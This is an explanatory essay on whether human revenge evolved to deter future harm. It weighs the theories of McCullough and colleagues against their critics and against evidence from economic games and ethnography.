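# Evidence that human revenge is tuned to deter, and whether AI systems share the tuning

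## What revenge, retribution and deterrence are, and how evidence could tell them apart

Revenge, or retaliation, is harm that a person does to someone who has harmed him, his kin or his allies. Anthropologists have found it in almost every society they have studied. *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, 2013) cites a survey of 60 societies, 57 of which had a custom of blood feud or capital punishment, recorded cases of either, or at least an openly stated desire for blood revenge. The paper also reports that the desire for revenge is a cause of 10 to 20 percent of homicides worldwide. Twentieth-century psychologists often treated this desire as a sign of disorder. Over the past few decades, biologists and evolutionary psychologists have developed a different account, in which the desire is a normal part of the human mind that evolved because it discouraged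 further harm.

In one of the online games in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment* (Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani, 2026), one player starts with 70 pence and another with 50. The second player can take 20 pence from the first. If that happens, the victim may pay 10 pence to destroy 30 pence of the thief's money. A victim who pays leaves with 40 pence instead of 50, and the thief leaves with 40 instead of 70. The victim does not get the stolen money back, and the two will not play again. One explanation for why a victim would still pay is that the thief deserved it. Another is that thieves tend to leave alone people who retaliate, so over many generations the urge to retaliate did people more good than harm, even if it gains this victim nothing today.

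Retribution means punishing because the offender deserves it, whatever follows from the punishment. Deterrence means discouraging future harm. It is specific (lawyers often say "special") when it works on the same offender and general when it works on others who learn of the punishment. A shopkeeper who beats a thief achieves specific deterrence if that thief stays away, and general deterrence if other thieves hear about it and stay away too. The same act can involve revenge, retribution and deterrence, because revenge is a kind of act, retribution is a reason for acting, and deterrence is an effect, which may or may not be anyone's reason.

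McCullough and colleagues count harm as revenge only if it comes from a mental system that natural selection shaped for deterrence. That is a reasonable way to state a hypothesis, but it makes the claim that revenge evolved to deter true by definition. The plainer definition leaves that claim open to evidence.

### Motive and function

A proximate motive is what a person feels or wants when acting, such as anger or a wish for justice. An ultimate function is the effect on survival and reproduction that caused a psychological mechanism to evolve. The two can be very different. *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2016) points out that men can feel desire for women who they know are using contraception, and nobody concludes from this that sexual desire did not evolve to promote reproduction.

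Revenge may work the same way. Wiegman notes in *Payback without Bookkeeping* that an avenger may aim only at payback, with no thought of what it will bring, and the function of the motive can still be to secure a future benefit. There is also reason to expect a motive that ignores consequences. Once a theft is over, hitting back takes effort or risk and undoes nothing, so a victim who weighs the matter coolly will often let it go. A thief who knows this can steal from him more safely than from a victim whose anger will make him strike back regardless of the consequences. A feeling that the thief deserves to suffer could therefore deter better than a plan to deter.

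Evidence of a retributive motive therefore does not refute a deterrent function. If every avenger in a survey said the offender deserved it and none mentioned the future, the survey would have measured their motives, and revenge could still function to deter. Likewise, evidence that revenge evolved to deter would not show that people who talk of justice are insincere.

A behavior's function also depends on the effects it had in the past, which it may no longer have. Wolves disappeared from the range of Colorado's yellow-bellied marmots in the 1930s, yet the marmots still stop feeding and hide when they see a life-sized picture of a wolf. McCullough and colleagues use this example to explain why people in economic experiments pay to punish even when the rules ensure they can't gain by it. Under their mismatch hypothesis, people punish in anonymous one-time encounters because human psychology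 evolved where dealings were mostly repeated and known to others. Outside the laboratory, they count a driver's aggression toward a stranger who wronged him on the road as revenge, even though he will never meet the stranger again and the aggression deters nobody.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it becomes untestable if revenge that deters counts as support and revenge that cannot deter is dismissed as a misfire. McCullough and colleagues accept that examining the mechanism's design avoids this problem. A mechanism that evolved for some effect should have features suited to producing it, and if those features are missing, the claim loses support.

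### What each account predicts

Deterrence works only through what people know and expect. A punishment nobody knows about cannot deter anyone, and punishing someone who will never have another chance to offend can deter only others. A psychology tuned to deter should therefore respond to cues about who will learn of the punishment and what future interactions are likely.

The plainest cue is an audience effect, a change in behavior caused by the belief that others will learn of it. If revenge serves general deterrence, victims should retaliate more when others are watching. But people may punish in public for other reasons, such as to look trustworthy, so an audience effect is consistent with deterrence but doesn't prove it.

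Expected future dealings are a less simple cue. The weight that later encounters have in a present choice is called the shadow of the future. Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012), in *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, derive a prediction from the idea that punishment is a way of bargaining for better treatment. Someone who punishes privately can recover what they lose by punishing only if the relationship continues. So people should punish the partners they mean to keep and walk away from the rest, and they should be more willing to cooperate with a cheat they have punished than with one they have not. But a continuing relationship also makes revenge riskier, because the offender can strike back and may be worth keeping as a partner. McCullough and colleagues propose a separate system for forgiveness for this reason. The deterrence account therefore requires revenge to depend on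 future dealings. Whether revenge rises or falls in a given case depends on how the benefit of deterring compares with those risks.

For specific deterrence, it matters whether the offender understands why he was punished. Acknowledgment is a sign from him that he does, and in a fuller form he also admits that the act was wrong. If revenge is for changing his behavior, it should satisfy the avenger only when the offender understands the reason for it. Hidden punishment, which the offender never learns about, should be worth little to the avenger. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) observe in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* that ordinary punishment mixes the motives of retribution and deterrence, since it hurts the offender and tells him that he broke a norm. Hidden punishment still hurts him but doesn't tell him this.

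If people take revenge only to give offenders what they deserve, then only the gravity of the wrong and the guilt of the offender should matter, and none of these cues should. A theft is just as wrong when nobody sees it or when the thief and victim will never meet again. Acknowledgment is the weakest of these tests, because someone might hold that an offender who never knows he is being punished has not yet had what he deserves.

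Intention does not separate desert from deterrence, because a deliberate offender is both guiltier than a careless one and more likely to reoffend. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, list two better cues for specific deterrence: whether the offender is able to change, and whether he is likely to reoffend. Even these cues can affect what people consider fair. *Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns in a Small-Scale Society* reports experiments in which Americans and Mentawai horticulturalists in Indonesia wanted penalties beyond restitution, and higher ones for repeat offenders. The feeling that an offender deserves punishment may therefore be partly tuned to deter.

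There is a third possibility besides tuned deterrence and pure desert. Revenge could be a blunt habit that deters on average without tracking any of the cues. Paper wasps build elaborate nests by following very simple rules, with no blueprint, and Wiegman suspects that payback began in a similarly simple way, long before there were primates. A rat that attacks whatever hurts it can discourage rivals without telling an accident from an insult. (Wiegman himself thinks that contests over territory and other resources explain the origin of payback better than deterrence does.)

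Bluntness may even have advantages. *Evolution of Flexibility and Rigidity in Retaliatory Punishment* (Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a game between a thief and a victim. A player who learns can adjust to each opponent, but in competitive games learning can also lead him to make systematically bad choices. For example, a victim who learns that punishing lowers his own payoff may stop just when continuing would have ended the thefts.

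People who take revenge out of blunt habit should be as indifferent to audience, future and acknowledgment as people who punish purely because it is deserved. Intention can help distinguish the two, because desert requires guilt and habit does not. In one version of the theft game, Claessens and colleagues told participants that a computer would decide whether the other player stole. Victims who care about desert or deterrence should not punish the other player for that loss, whereas victims who simply hit back at whoever profited from it would.

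Revenge that responds to the cues supports tuning, while revenge that does not respond counts against tuning but leaves open whether revenge evolved because it deterred. A response to the cues does not by itself show that the tuning evolved, since a person who reasoned carefully about his interests would respond to many of them too. Responses that persist where they can bring no gain are stronger evidence that it evolved.

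Victims might also punish because they dislike having less money than the thief, even if they care little about the theft itself. In the theft that cost the victim 20 pence, punishment left both players with 40, so it could have served this motive. Raihani and Bshary argue that much punishment is competitive in this way, a means of catching up with or overtaking the target. To separate the motives, Claessens and colleagues also ran a version in which the thief starts with 10 pence and the victim with 70. After the theft the thief has 30 and the victim 50, so a victim who only minds being worse off has no reason to punish. Retribution and deterrence still give the victim as much reason to punish as before.

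### The games that supply much of the evidence

Researchers often study punishment with games played for real money. In these games, costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to reduce another player's. Many of the experiments use an anonymous one-shot game, in which people interact only once and never learn each other's identity. A player who wanted only to maximize his earnings would never punish in such a game.

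In the dictator game, one player receives a sum, such as $10, and decides how much to give a second player, who has no say in the split.

The ultimatum game adds a right of refusal. One player proposes how to divide the $10, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing, so a responder who turns down $2 gives up $2 to make the proposer lose $8. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* describes a model of repeated play in which responders who reject every unfair offer gain a reputation as tough bargainers, and fair offers prevail in the long run.

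In the trust game, an investor can send money to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, often by three, and the trustee returns as much as he chooses. If the investor sends $10 and it is tripled, the trustee receives $30. He can return $15, which leaves both players better off than at the start, or keep everything. In some versions, the players can then pay to reduce each other's earnings.

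In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gains $1 if both cooperate and nothing if both defect, while a lone defector gains $2 and the other player loses $1. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. When the game repeats, a player can answer defection with defection. Defecting back is weaker evidence of revenge than rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game, because it also protects the player from another loss.

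A public goods game extends the problem to a group. Four players have $10 each and choose how much to put in a common pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. If three put in everything and the fourth nothing, the pool of $30 becomes $60 and each player draws $15. The contributors end with $15 and the free-rider with $25. In the version with punishment, players then see what the others gave and can pay to reduce another player's earnings. At a rate of $1 for every $3 removed, a contributor who spends $3 cuts the free-rider's earnings to $16 and is left with $12. If the free-rider then starts contributing, everyone who stays in a group with him benefits, including those who paid nothing to punish him.

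In all these cases the punisher is a victim, or one of several, and researchers call this second-party punishment. In third-party punishment, the offence did not harm the punisher. In the version Krasnow and colleagues used in 2016, a dictator divides $10 with a recipient while an onlooker holds $5 of his own. Each dollar the onlooker spends destroys 20 percent of what the dictator kept. If the dictator keeps $7.50 and the onlooker spends $2, the dictator loses $3. The dictator then has $4.50, the recipient $2.50 and the onlooker $3.

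An onlooker who punishes an offender has suffered nothing himself, so his act is not revenge unless the victim is his kin or ally. It could still come from a psychology of deterrence. In a small community, a man who mistreats someone else in front of you may well mistreat you next, and Krasnow and colleagues argue that third-party punishment grew out of that risk. Others hold that it exists to uphold the rules of the group. If they are right, we would expect the onlooker to respond to the offence whether or not he could be the next victim.

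## How retaliation could deter future harm

Many animals attack those that have injured them. In 1995, the biologists Clutton-Brock and Parker proposed that retaliating benefits an animal because the offender becomes less likely to repeat the injury. They called this punishment and defined it as accepting a loss to inflict a loss on another animal, with a delayed benefit to the punisher. McCullough and colleagues build on this proposal but do not require each act of revenge to bring a benefit.

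In their model, a victim learns from an injury how little the offender values the victim's welfare. Anger then moves the victim to retaliate. The offender and anyone else who knows what happened now expect to gain less by exploiting that victim.

### What a victim learns from an injury

The model is based on what the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby and colleagues named the welfare tradeoff ratio, the weight a person gives to another's welfare relative to his own when deciding what to do. If a man's ratio toward his neighbor is 1:1, he will cost the neighbor a dollar only if he gains at least a dollar. At 1:2, he will cost the neighbor up to two dollars to gain one. At zero, he would do any amount of damage for a trivial gain. The ratio can be negative toward an enemy, which means he would pay to harm the enemy.

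Suppose someone breaks a $290 car window to steal $10 in coins. He gains $10 and costs the owner $300, so he gives the owner's welfare at most a thirtieth of the weight he gives his own. A pickpocket who takes $10 shows only that he does not value his victim's welfare above his own. Accidental harm is no evidence of how someone weighs the victim's welfare against his own, so victims have reason to care about intention even if they don't care about guilt.

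Victims get angry when someone treats them worse than they expected that person to. Nobody resents strangers for not handing over the contents of their wallets. Parents put up with tantrums and constant demands because they expect small children to show them little regard, but the same behavior from a friend would end the friendship.

The ratio has two forms. A person's intrinsic ratio toward someone reflects his own stake in that person's welfare, as with a child, a mate or a close friend. It guides him even when the other person will never find out what he did. His monitored ratio reflects what the other person, or that person's kin and friends, might do if they found out, so it should be higher toward people who are strong, rich or well connected. Someone who treats a feared coworker carefully but criticizes him in private has a high monitored ratio and a low intrinsic ratio toward him.

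### How anger could change what others expect

According to the recalibration theory of anger (Sell and colleagues, 2009), anger evolved because it led other people to place a higher value on the angry person's welfare. McCullough and colleagues explain revenge in a similar way and treat anger as the motive that produces it. They add that revenge raises the monitored ratio, which is the weight the offender gives the victim's welfare when the victim can notice and respond. The offender may then be more careful around the victim even if he cares no more about him than before.

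Sell and colleagues also found that physically stronger men were more prone to anger, had fought more and had won more of their conflicts. Among women, attractiveness predicted proneness to anger and strength did not, perhaps because attractive women find it easier to recruit allies. The pattern fits the idea that people get angry more readily when they are likely to win a conflict. But these are correlations, so they can't rule out that strong men have learned from experience that anger works for them.

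Retaliation also demands a good deal of the offender. Suppose he gains 2 by costing the victim 1, and the victim then costs him 3. The offence has turned out to be a bad deal, but it is over, and he will stop only if he expects the same response next time. McCullough and colleagues set out what he must be able to do:

- keep some stored measure of how carefully to treat this victim, which retaliation can change;
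- register how much he gained from the offence and how much the retaliation cost him;
- connect the retaliation to his own act;
- infer that someone who retaliated once is likely to do so again in similar situations;
- judge which other acts would provoke the same response.

Hidden punishment breaks the connection between act and response, and acknowledgment shows that the offender has made it.

Retaliating once may also fail to convince an offender that the victim would retaliate again. Nothing forces the victim to do so, and the offender may decide that he merely caught the victim on a bad day. McCullough and colleagues compare this to a problem in international relations, where a state that wants to deter war has to convince others that it would retaliate even in the last stage of a conflict.

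To be deterred, onlookers also have to recognize that the act they are considering resembles the offender's, know that the retaliation was a response to that offense, and estimate what the avenger would do to them. Someone who sees a man throw a punch but doesn't know what provoked it learns little about how to avoid being punched.

### When retaliation pays

McCullough and colleagues describe the costs and benefits of revenge in words. The following inequality is not theirs, but it illustrates their logic. Retaliation pays when

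h(m·d + n·m′·d′) > k + R

where

- h is the harm the victim suffers in each attack;
- m is the number of future opportunities the offender will have to attack;
- d is the fall in his chance of attacking at each opportunity, compared with what it would be if the victim let the matter go;
- n is the number of observers, and m′ and d′ are the same two quantities for each of them;
- k is the cost of retaliating, including the risk that the offender strikes back;
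- R is the value of the relationship that the victim loses by retaliating.

Suppose an attack does 10 units of harm, and retaliating leaves the victim 8 units worse off. The offender will have three more opportunities to attack, and retaliation lowers his chance of attacking at each one by 0.4. Retaliation then prevents 10 × 3 × 0.4 = 12 units of expected harm, for a net gain of 4. The table changes one of these assumptions at a time.

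| Situation | Harm prevented | Cost | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three future opportunities, no observers | 12 | 8 | +4 |
| The two will never meet again (m = 0) | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| The offender learns nothing (d = 0) | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| The victim loses a relationship worth 6 (R = 6) | 12 | 14 | −2 |
| Five observers (m′ = 1, d′ = 0.2) | 22 | 8 | +14 |

The five observers add 10 units to the payoff from revenge, whether or not the offender returns or learns. Revenge on someone who will never return, or who cannot learn, therefore loses 8 units in private but gains 2 in front of the observers. An audience should make the most difference when the offender is not worth deterring.

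However, observers should matter only if they might later have a chance to harm the victim. Otherwise m′ is zero, and their presence adds no deterrent benefit. The best experiment on audiences would therefore compare observers who could exploit the victim later with observers who could not. If people retaliate just as much in front of both, they may only be trying to look good.

Acknowledgment after a punishment is a sign that d is high, so the victim has no need to punish again. An apology before any punishment should make the victim less inclined to punish at all. If the offender has convincingly given up attacking, the chance of another attack is already low, and retaliation can't lower it much further.

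The effect of expected future dealings is harder to predict, because they can raise both sides of the inequality. In the example, each future meeting adds 10 × 0.4 = 4 units to the benefit of retaliating. But if the offender is also a useful partner, retaliation may destroy the value of those meetings. Suppose the victim would lose 2 units per meeting. With three meetings, the benefit is 12 and the loss is 8 + 6 = 14, so retaliation isn't worthwhile. With six, the benefit is 24 and the loss is 8 + 12 = 20, so it is worthwhile. If the victim would instead lose 5 units per meeting, the loss exceeds the benefit by 11 with three meetings and by 14 with six.

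A longer future therefore favors revenge against a partner who offers little, and restraint toward one who offers a lot. McCullough and colleagues similarly suggest that revenge could pay off in long relationships once the value of the relationship is held constant. Telling participants only that they will meet again changes both the need to deter and the partner's value, so either more revenge or less would fit the theory. A useful test has to vary those two factors separately.

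### Forgiveness as the companion system

Revenge often does the avenger more harm than good, even when it deters. The act itself may take little effort, but the offender and his allies can retaliate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a single defection can start a long exchange of defections between two players who each copy the other's last move. A player who sometimes answers defection with cooperation can end the exchange. Revenge on a friend or relative also harms someone whose welfare the avenger depends on, and it may turn a friend into an enemy.

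McCullough and colleagues propose that a forgiveness system holds revenge back in such cases. A victim who forgives lets the offender know that the act did harm and that good relations can resume if it doesn't happen again. He also tries to raise the offender's intrinsic ratio rather than the monitored one, for example by reminding him of past favors. Victims can also forgo revenge without forgiving. A weak victim may put up with a bully because resisting would leave him worse off, and a victim who expects little from either revenge or the relationship may just avoid the offender.

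The choice between revenge and forgiveness depends on two estimates: how likely the offender is to exploit the victim again, and how much the relationship will be worth. Apologies affect the first estimate, but they are easy to fake, so offenders are more convincing when they pay compensation, provide repeated benefits or put themselves at the victim's mercy. Some studies have found that an offender who admits guilt without remorse or compensation is harder to forgive than one who admits nothing. This fits the model, because such an admission confirms that he meant to do harm and gives no sign that he has changed.

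McCoy and Shackelford, in a commentary on the model, doubt that sincere forgiveness could evolve. They argue that the harm from the offence is certain while the benefits of forgiving are only probable, so natural selection should favor people who pretend to forgive and wait for a chance to retaliate. But the victim has suffered that harm whether or not he forgives, so it can't count against forgiving. Their warning that a forgiven offender may offend again is more convincing, but McCullough and colleagues already make forgiveness depend on that risk.

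### Does revenge need a system of its own?

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the model with 27 commentaries and a reply. In one commentary, Holbrook, Fessler and Gervais accept that anger evolved to deter, but they see no need for a separate revenge system. They argue that people can already classify events, take other people's perspectives, predict the future and weigh benefits against drawbacks, and that anger directs these general abilities at whoever did the harm. They also suggest that victims who retaliate harder in public may be acting on a general concern for reputation, since people also give more to charity and show more shame when others are present.

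Dellis and Spurrett propose an even broader system, one for reciprocity in general, that repays both favors and injuries. They say they would change their minds if, for instance, some people with brain damage could still return favors but no longer retaliated, or the reverse.

McCullough and colleagues reply that a list of general abilities doesn't predict what an injured person will do. Someone with foresight and a concern for reputation could try to become known for staying cheerful when people rob him. A deterrent function explains why victims get angry and retaliate instead. They also say that behavior suited to its function can be good evidence for a separate system, even without evidence from brain damage.

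The reply works against an account based on general abilities alone, but Holbrook and colleagues had already argued that anger directs those abilities. Both sides think anger evolved to deter, and they now disagree mostly about whether sensitivity to audiences, kinship and strength is specific to revenge or comes from systems that also serve other purposes. If Holbrook and colleagues are right, an audience effect is weaker evidence that revenge itself is tuned, because people change much of their behavior when others are watching.

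Karremans and van der Wal report a finding that is hard to explain with a dedicated forgiveness system. In their studies, 11- and 12-year-olds were more willing to forgive friends than to forgive other children, but those with poor impulse control showed almost no such difference. McCullough and colleagues reply that other systems can modify the inputs and outputs of the revenge and forgiveness systems. That may be true, but the more other systems intervene, the harder it becomes to distinguish the dedicated systems they propose from the collection of general abilities that Holbrook and colleagues describe.

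### Can a model of two people explain revenge in groups?

Ross objects that the model starts with two isolated people, when human revenge and forgiveness depend on a wider society. He argues that the most common form of revenge is probably gossip, which needs listeners. Saying "I forgive you" has meaning only in a community, where it carries a promise to stop spreading blame and lets a disgraced person return to trade and cooperation. In the inequality, Ross would treat the effect on observers as the main part of the benefit and the offender's own future behavior as a special case.

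Ross also argues that revenge and forgiveness can persist together because people are susceptible to shame. McCullough and colleagues respond that shame is a proximate cause and cannot explain why the mechanisms evolved. That objection is fair for shame but would not apply to gossip, which makes punishment easier and spreads the news of it, and so affects whether revenge is advantageous.

Other patterns of revenge involve at least three people. Pietraszewski points out that a victim may attack the offender's friend. The offender can then expect his friend to suffer again if he repeats the attack, so he has a reason to stop even if the victim is too weak to hurt him directly. McCullough and colleagues recognize that people take revenge on an offender's kin and friends, but they designed their model for conflicts between individuals. They take no position on whether the same psychology governs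 conflict between groups.

### Does widespread revenge show that it evolved to deter?

Wereha and Racine think McCullough and colleagues infer an evolved function too readily. People still face the problem of deterring others, as they did in the distant past. Every child grows up among people who may harm him, and he could develop a habit of revenge from general social abilities and experience. If so, revenge may be universal because people everywhere grow up under similar conditions.

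McCullough and colleagues reply that an evolved mechanism also has to develop in each person, so development and evolution are not rival explanations. They add that their critics' approach makes no prediction that data could contradict. The first reply is right, but the universality of revenge is still not strong evidence of an evolved mechanism, because people can learn to retaliate wherever retaliation works. Better evidence would be features that experience is unlikely to teach, such as persisting with punishment that loses the punisher money at first.

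Gintis raises a related objection, that people take revenge even when it cannot improve their reputation. He concludes that they often do so because someone has violated a moral norm. McCullough and colleagues answer with the mismatch hypothesis.

Sell's own commentary raises a problem for tests that use acknowledgment. He distinguishes anger from hatred, which he thinks evolved to deal with people whose very existence harms one's interests, such as a rival for a mate or a persistent bully. Anger achieves its purpose when the offender starts to treat the angry person better, whereas hatred achieves its purpose when the target is dead, weakened or cast out, even if the target never learns who was responsible. A person acting on hatred should therefore be unmoved by apologies and content with sabotage or malicious gossip. Evidence that avengers enjoy hidden punishment would count against deterrence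 as the purpose of that punishment, but the punishment could still have some other evolved function.

### A simpler and older origin

Wiegman agrees that revenge is an evolved instinct but doubts that it began as a way to change welfare tradeoff ratios. To track them, an animal must tell deliberate harm from accidental harm, and researchers have found that ability in only a handful of species besides humans. If revenge requires this ability, it is probably no older than the primates. Yet rats, whose minds are much simpler, do something that looks a lot like revenge.

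A male rat with an established territory attacks unfamiliar males that enter it, even if he has never fought before. The intruder usually tries to flee or to protect his back, which the resident tries to bite. If the intruder can't get out of the cage, the attacks can continue for almost an hour. The later attacks should add little, because a rat that has lost one fight is already more likely to lose the next, even to an opponent of equal size and aggressiveness. Wiegman concludes that the attacks are poorly suited to deterrence. But the cage weakens this argument, because in the wild a beaten intruder can usually leave, so an urge to attack until he is gone would seldom waste much effort.

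Wiegman's alternative comes from a model of animal contests called the war of attrition. Two animals want the same thing, their losses from competing grow as the contest goes on, and whichever persists longer wins. No fixed persistence time is stable in a population, because an animal that held out a moment longer would win every contest with almost the same losses. The stable strategy is to choose a time at random, from a distribution in which the average loss from persisting for the full chosen time equals the value of the prize. If the prize is worth 10, each animal wins half the time and so gains 5 on average. It also loses 5 on average by competing, since the contest ends when the less persistent animal gives up. The animals would do better to toss a coin for the prize, which would still bring them 5 on average without the losses.

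Animals can also use ownership instead of a coin to decide who gets the prize. If whoever arrived first always keeps it, and each animal arrives first about half the time, they all average 5 without fighting. But animals that ignored the rule could take whatever they liked if owners never fought back, so owners must be ready to fight when challenged. In the model, an owner fights for a random time from the same distribution as before. The average loss it is prepared to impose therefore equals the value of what the challenger wants to take, and Wiegman calls this the most primitive form of payback. This readiness to fight has to be instinctive, because if owners had to learn from rewards that fighting back was worthwhile, challengers could spread before enough owners had learned it.

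On this account, payback evolved to enforce a convention rather than to protect the individual. Wiegman points out that a population could have settled on the opposite rule, that the newcomer takes the prize. Newcomers would then do the fighting, but their fighting would not stop anyone from taking the prize from them later. He infers that under either rule, fighting serves to keep rival strategies from spreading.

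This is the most doubtful step in his argument. Wiegman himself notes that the biologist Richard Dawkins is skeptical of population-level functions, and that the opposite rule is rare in nature. Where owners win, the individual owner also benefits, because a challenger who has lost a fight is easier to drive off next time.

Wiegman suggests that any frustrated expectation of reward can trigger payback. Infants get angry when an expected reward fails to arrive, even though nobody has shown a low regard for their welfare, and adults get angry at vending machines. An insult from a friend may provoke anger for the same reason, because people expect better from friends. Intention would then matter to adults mainly because it affects what they expect of each other.

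Wiegman allows that natural selection may later have adapted payback for deterrence, and McCullough and colleagues say they did not mean to take a strong stand on how complex the system must be. Revenge could therefore have evolved to deter even if nothing in the mind corresponds to a welfare tradeoff ratio. But if Wiegman is right about the origin of revenge, much of people's sensitivity to intentions, audiences and future dealings may come from learning and reasoning added to an old, simple impulse. If so, people who retaliate impulsively should often ignore those cues.

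## Whether retaliation does deter

An urge to retaliate could have evolved as a deterrent only if retaliation often deterred people and if avengers or their kin gained from it. The second condition is harder to meet, because retaliation may harm the avenger more than it protects him, or other people may get most of the benefit.

### The threat of retaliation

In an experiment by Diamond (1977), male undergraduates wrote an essay, and a confederate of the experimenter criticized it harshly. As McCullough and colleagues describe it, the students came back 24 hours later and could give the critic ten electric shocks of varying strength. The shocks were fake. Half of the students believed they would then swap roles with the critic and receive shocks themselves, and they chose weaker shocks than the other half.

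The prospect of retaliation can therefore restrain aggression, at least when it seems certain and close. But the students learned of the danger from the experimental set-up, so they could skip the harder step in the theory, which is inferring the danger from something the critic had done. They were also responding to an insult, so the aggression that the threat reduced was itself revenge. Fear of retaliation can protect a victim from further attacks, but it can also stop him from hitting back.

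Threats work in bargaining too. People offer about 40 percent of the money in the ultimatum game but give only about 28 percent in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse. With $10 to split, the power to refuse is worth about $1.20 to the responder, and it costs him money only if he uses it.

McCullough and colleagues also draw on the sociologist Linda Molm's analysis of five laboratory studies, in which pairs of people interacted over 250 consecutive trials. On each trial, a person could reward their partner, punish them or withhold a reward. Pairs who more often punished in response to punishment or a withheld reward also rewarded each other more. Within a pair, the partner who more often answered punishment with punishment benefited more from it. Pairs whose members punished regardless of what their partner had just done rewarded each other less.

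This is what the theory predicts if an offender has to connect the punishment with his own act. But the pairs chose how often to punish, and paying close attention to each other's moves might explain both prompt retaliation and good cooperation. Most people also punished very little. Molm (1997), in *The effects of coercion*, attributes this to fear of loss, dependence on the partner and norms of fairness. When she removed the risk of retaliation, people punished more, and punishment became more effective.

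An offender also has to believe that punishment will come. Aquino, Gazzale and Jacobson tested several forms of punishment in a gift-exchange game, in which one player can return the other's generosity. Only punishment that was both severe and publicly promised in advance increased cooperation.

### A reputation for punishing

Victims can seldom make a binding promise to retaliate, but a reputation for retaliating might serve the same purpose. *Human cooperation based on punishment reputation* (dos Santos, Rankin and Wedekind, 2013) reports an experiment in which 163 students played a game in groups of seven to nine. In each turn, a donor could pay 1 Swiss franc to give a receiver 2 francs. The receiver could then pay 1 franc to make the donor lose 2. A screen showed each receiver's punishment score, which rose by a point for each refusal to give that the receiver punished and fell by a point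 for each one left unpunished. The screen never identified the donors, so nobody could earn a reputation for generosity.

A donor who refuses saves 1 franc but risks losing 2. If he cares only about money, he should therefore give when he thinks the chance of punishment is above one half. The receiver profits from punishing a refusal if it brings him an average of more than 0.5 extra donations over the rest of the game.

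Donors gave more often to receivers with high punishment scores, and on average the extra donations covered what the punishers had spent. But results varied widely between groups. In the 11 groups that played all 16 rounds under the same rules, the correlation between players' punishment scores and their net gains ranged from −0.80 to 0.78. Punishers did well in groups where donors favored receivers with high scores and badly where donors ignored the scores.

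Fear of punishment explains donors' generosity toward punishers better than admiration does. When the experimenters abolished punishment in four groups after the eighth round but went on showing the scores, donors stopped favoring people who had punished the selfish. In four other groups, the experimenters kept punishment but hid the scores, and both cooperation and the punishment of refusals fell.

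The rules of this game favored punishers, because donors could not punish someone for having punished them or choose whom to deal with. Arai notes in *Motivational systems in dyadic cooperation are designed for reputation-based partner choice* that a punitive reputation may deter cheats but also drive away cooperative partners. Where people can leave, a punisher may therefore lose partners because of his reputation.

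### Retaliation that costs more than it gains

*Winners don't punish* (Dreber, Rand and colleagues, 2008) reports the best-known experiment against the deterrence account. In it, 104 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas in anonymous pairs, with a 75 percent chance of another round after each one. Some participants could only cooperate or defect, and others could also punish. The table shows how each move changed the two players' scores.

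| Move | Effect on the player | Effect on the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | +2 or +3, depending on the version |
| Defect | +1 | −1 |
| Punish | −1 | −4 |

The option to punish raised cooperation from 21 to 52 percent of moves in the version where cooperating gave the partner 2 units, and from 43 to 60 percent in the other. Average earnings did not change significantly, because the losses from punishment offset the gains from cooperation. The more people punished, the less they earned, and in the first version the five highest earners never punished.

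Retaliation could leave both players with large losses. In one pair, a player cooperated, his partner defected, and he punished the partner for the next three rounds. The partner defected once more and then punished him for four rounds in a row. They finished with −20 and −14 units, when each could have made 6 if both had cooperated for all six rounds.

To check whether low earners had simply met more defectors, Dreber and colleagues looked only at what people did right after a partner defected. Those who tended to punish at that point earned less, and higher earners tended to defect in return.

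Defecting back is also retaliation, but it gains the retaliator 1 unit, while punishing costs him 1. The experiment therefore compares a cheap form of retaliation with an expensive one, and the cheap one did better. Someone who punishes a defection instead of defecting back gives up 2 units. In the first version, he is 3 units better off each time his partner cooperates instead of defecting, and on average three more rounds follow. Punishing beats defecting only if it wins him more than two-thirds of a round of extra cooperation. The negative correlation suggests that it usually didn't.

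The design also left out most of the benefit that a reputation could bring. Partners changed after each interaction and knew nothing of each other's past, so a punisher could influence only his current partner. Yet everyone who had the option to punish could benefit from partners' fear of it, including those who never punished. Punishment may therefore have deterred defection in this experiment without making the punishers better off. Dreber and colleagues conclude that punishment probably evolved for something other than cooperation, such as establishing dominance. That explanation overlaps with the deterrence account, because someone who forces others into submission also makes them less likely to exploit him.

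The possibility of retaliation does more harm in groups. Earlier public goods experiments had found that people contribute more when they can punish free-riders, but most did not let the free-riders retaliate. In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) added a stage in which they could. Cooperative players became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and the groups earned less than groups with no punishment. In the 2004 version of the paper, Nikiforakis reports that cooperation declined both in groups that stayed together and in groups whose members kept changing.

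A punisher in a public goods game risks being punished in return for a benefit that the whole group shares. A victim whose retaliation protects mainly himself has more reason to take that risk. The result is therefore stronger evidence against punishment as a way to discipline a group than against personal revenge. It still undermines any argument that infers the benefits of revenge from games in which the target can't fight back.

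### Societies with weak courts and police

If revenge deters, people should rely on it most where nobody else will punish offenders. Ericksen and Horton (1992) coded how 186 societies dealt with the killing, injury or insult of a relative by a member of another kin group. In 90 percent of the societies, they found clear evidence that individuals or kin groups took revenge, or that the law had forbidden it. For most of the rest, the data were missing or conflicting.

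Individual revenge was the main remedy among traditional foragers. In tribal societies, especially those that prized manly honor, relatives sought revenge together. Formal adjudication replaced feuding where outside political powers imposed the rule of law. *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology* (Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues, 2026) coded 3,961 ethnographic passages from 60 societies and likewise found less punishment by victims in societies with more division of labor and political integration.

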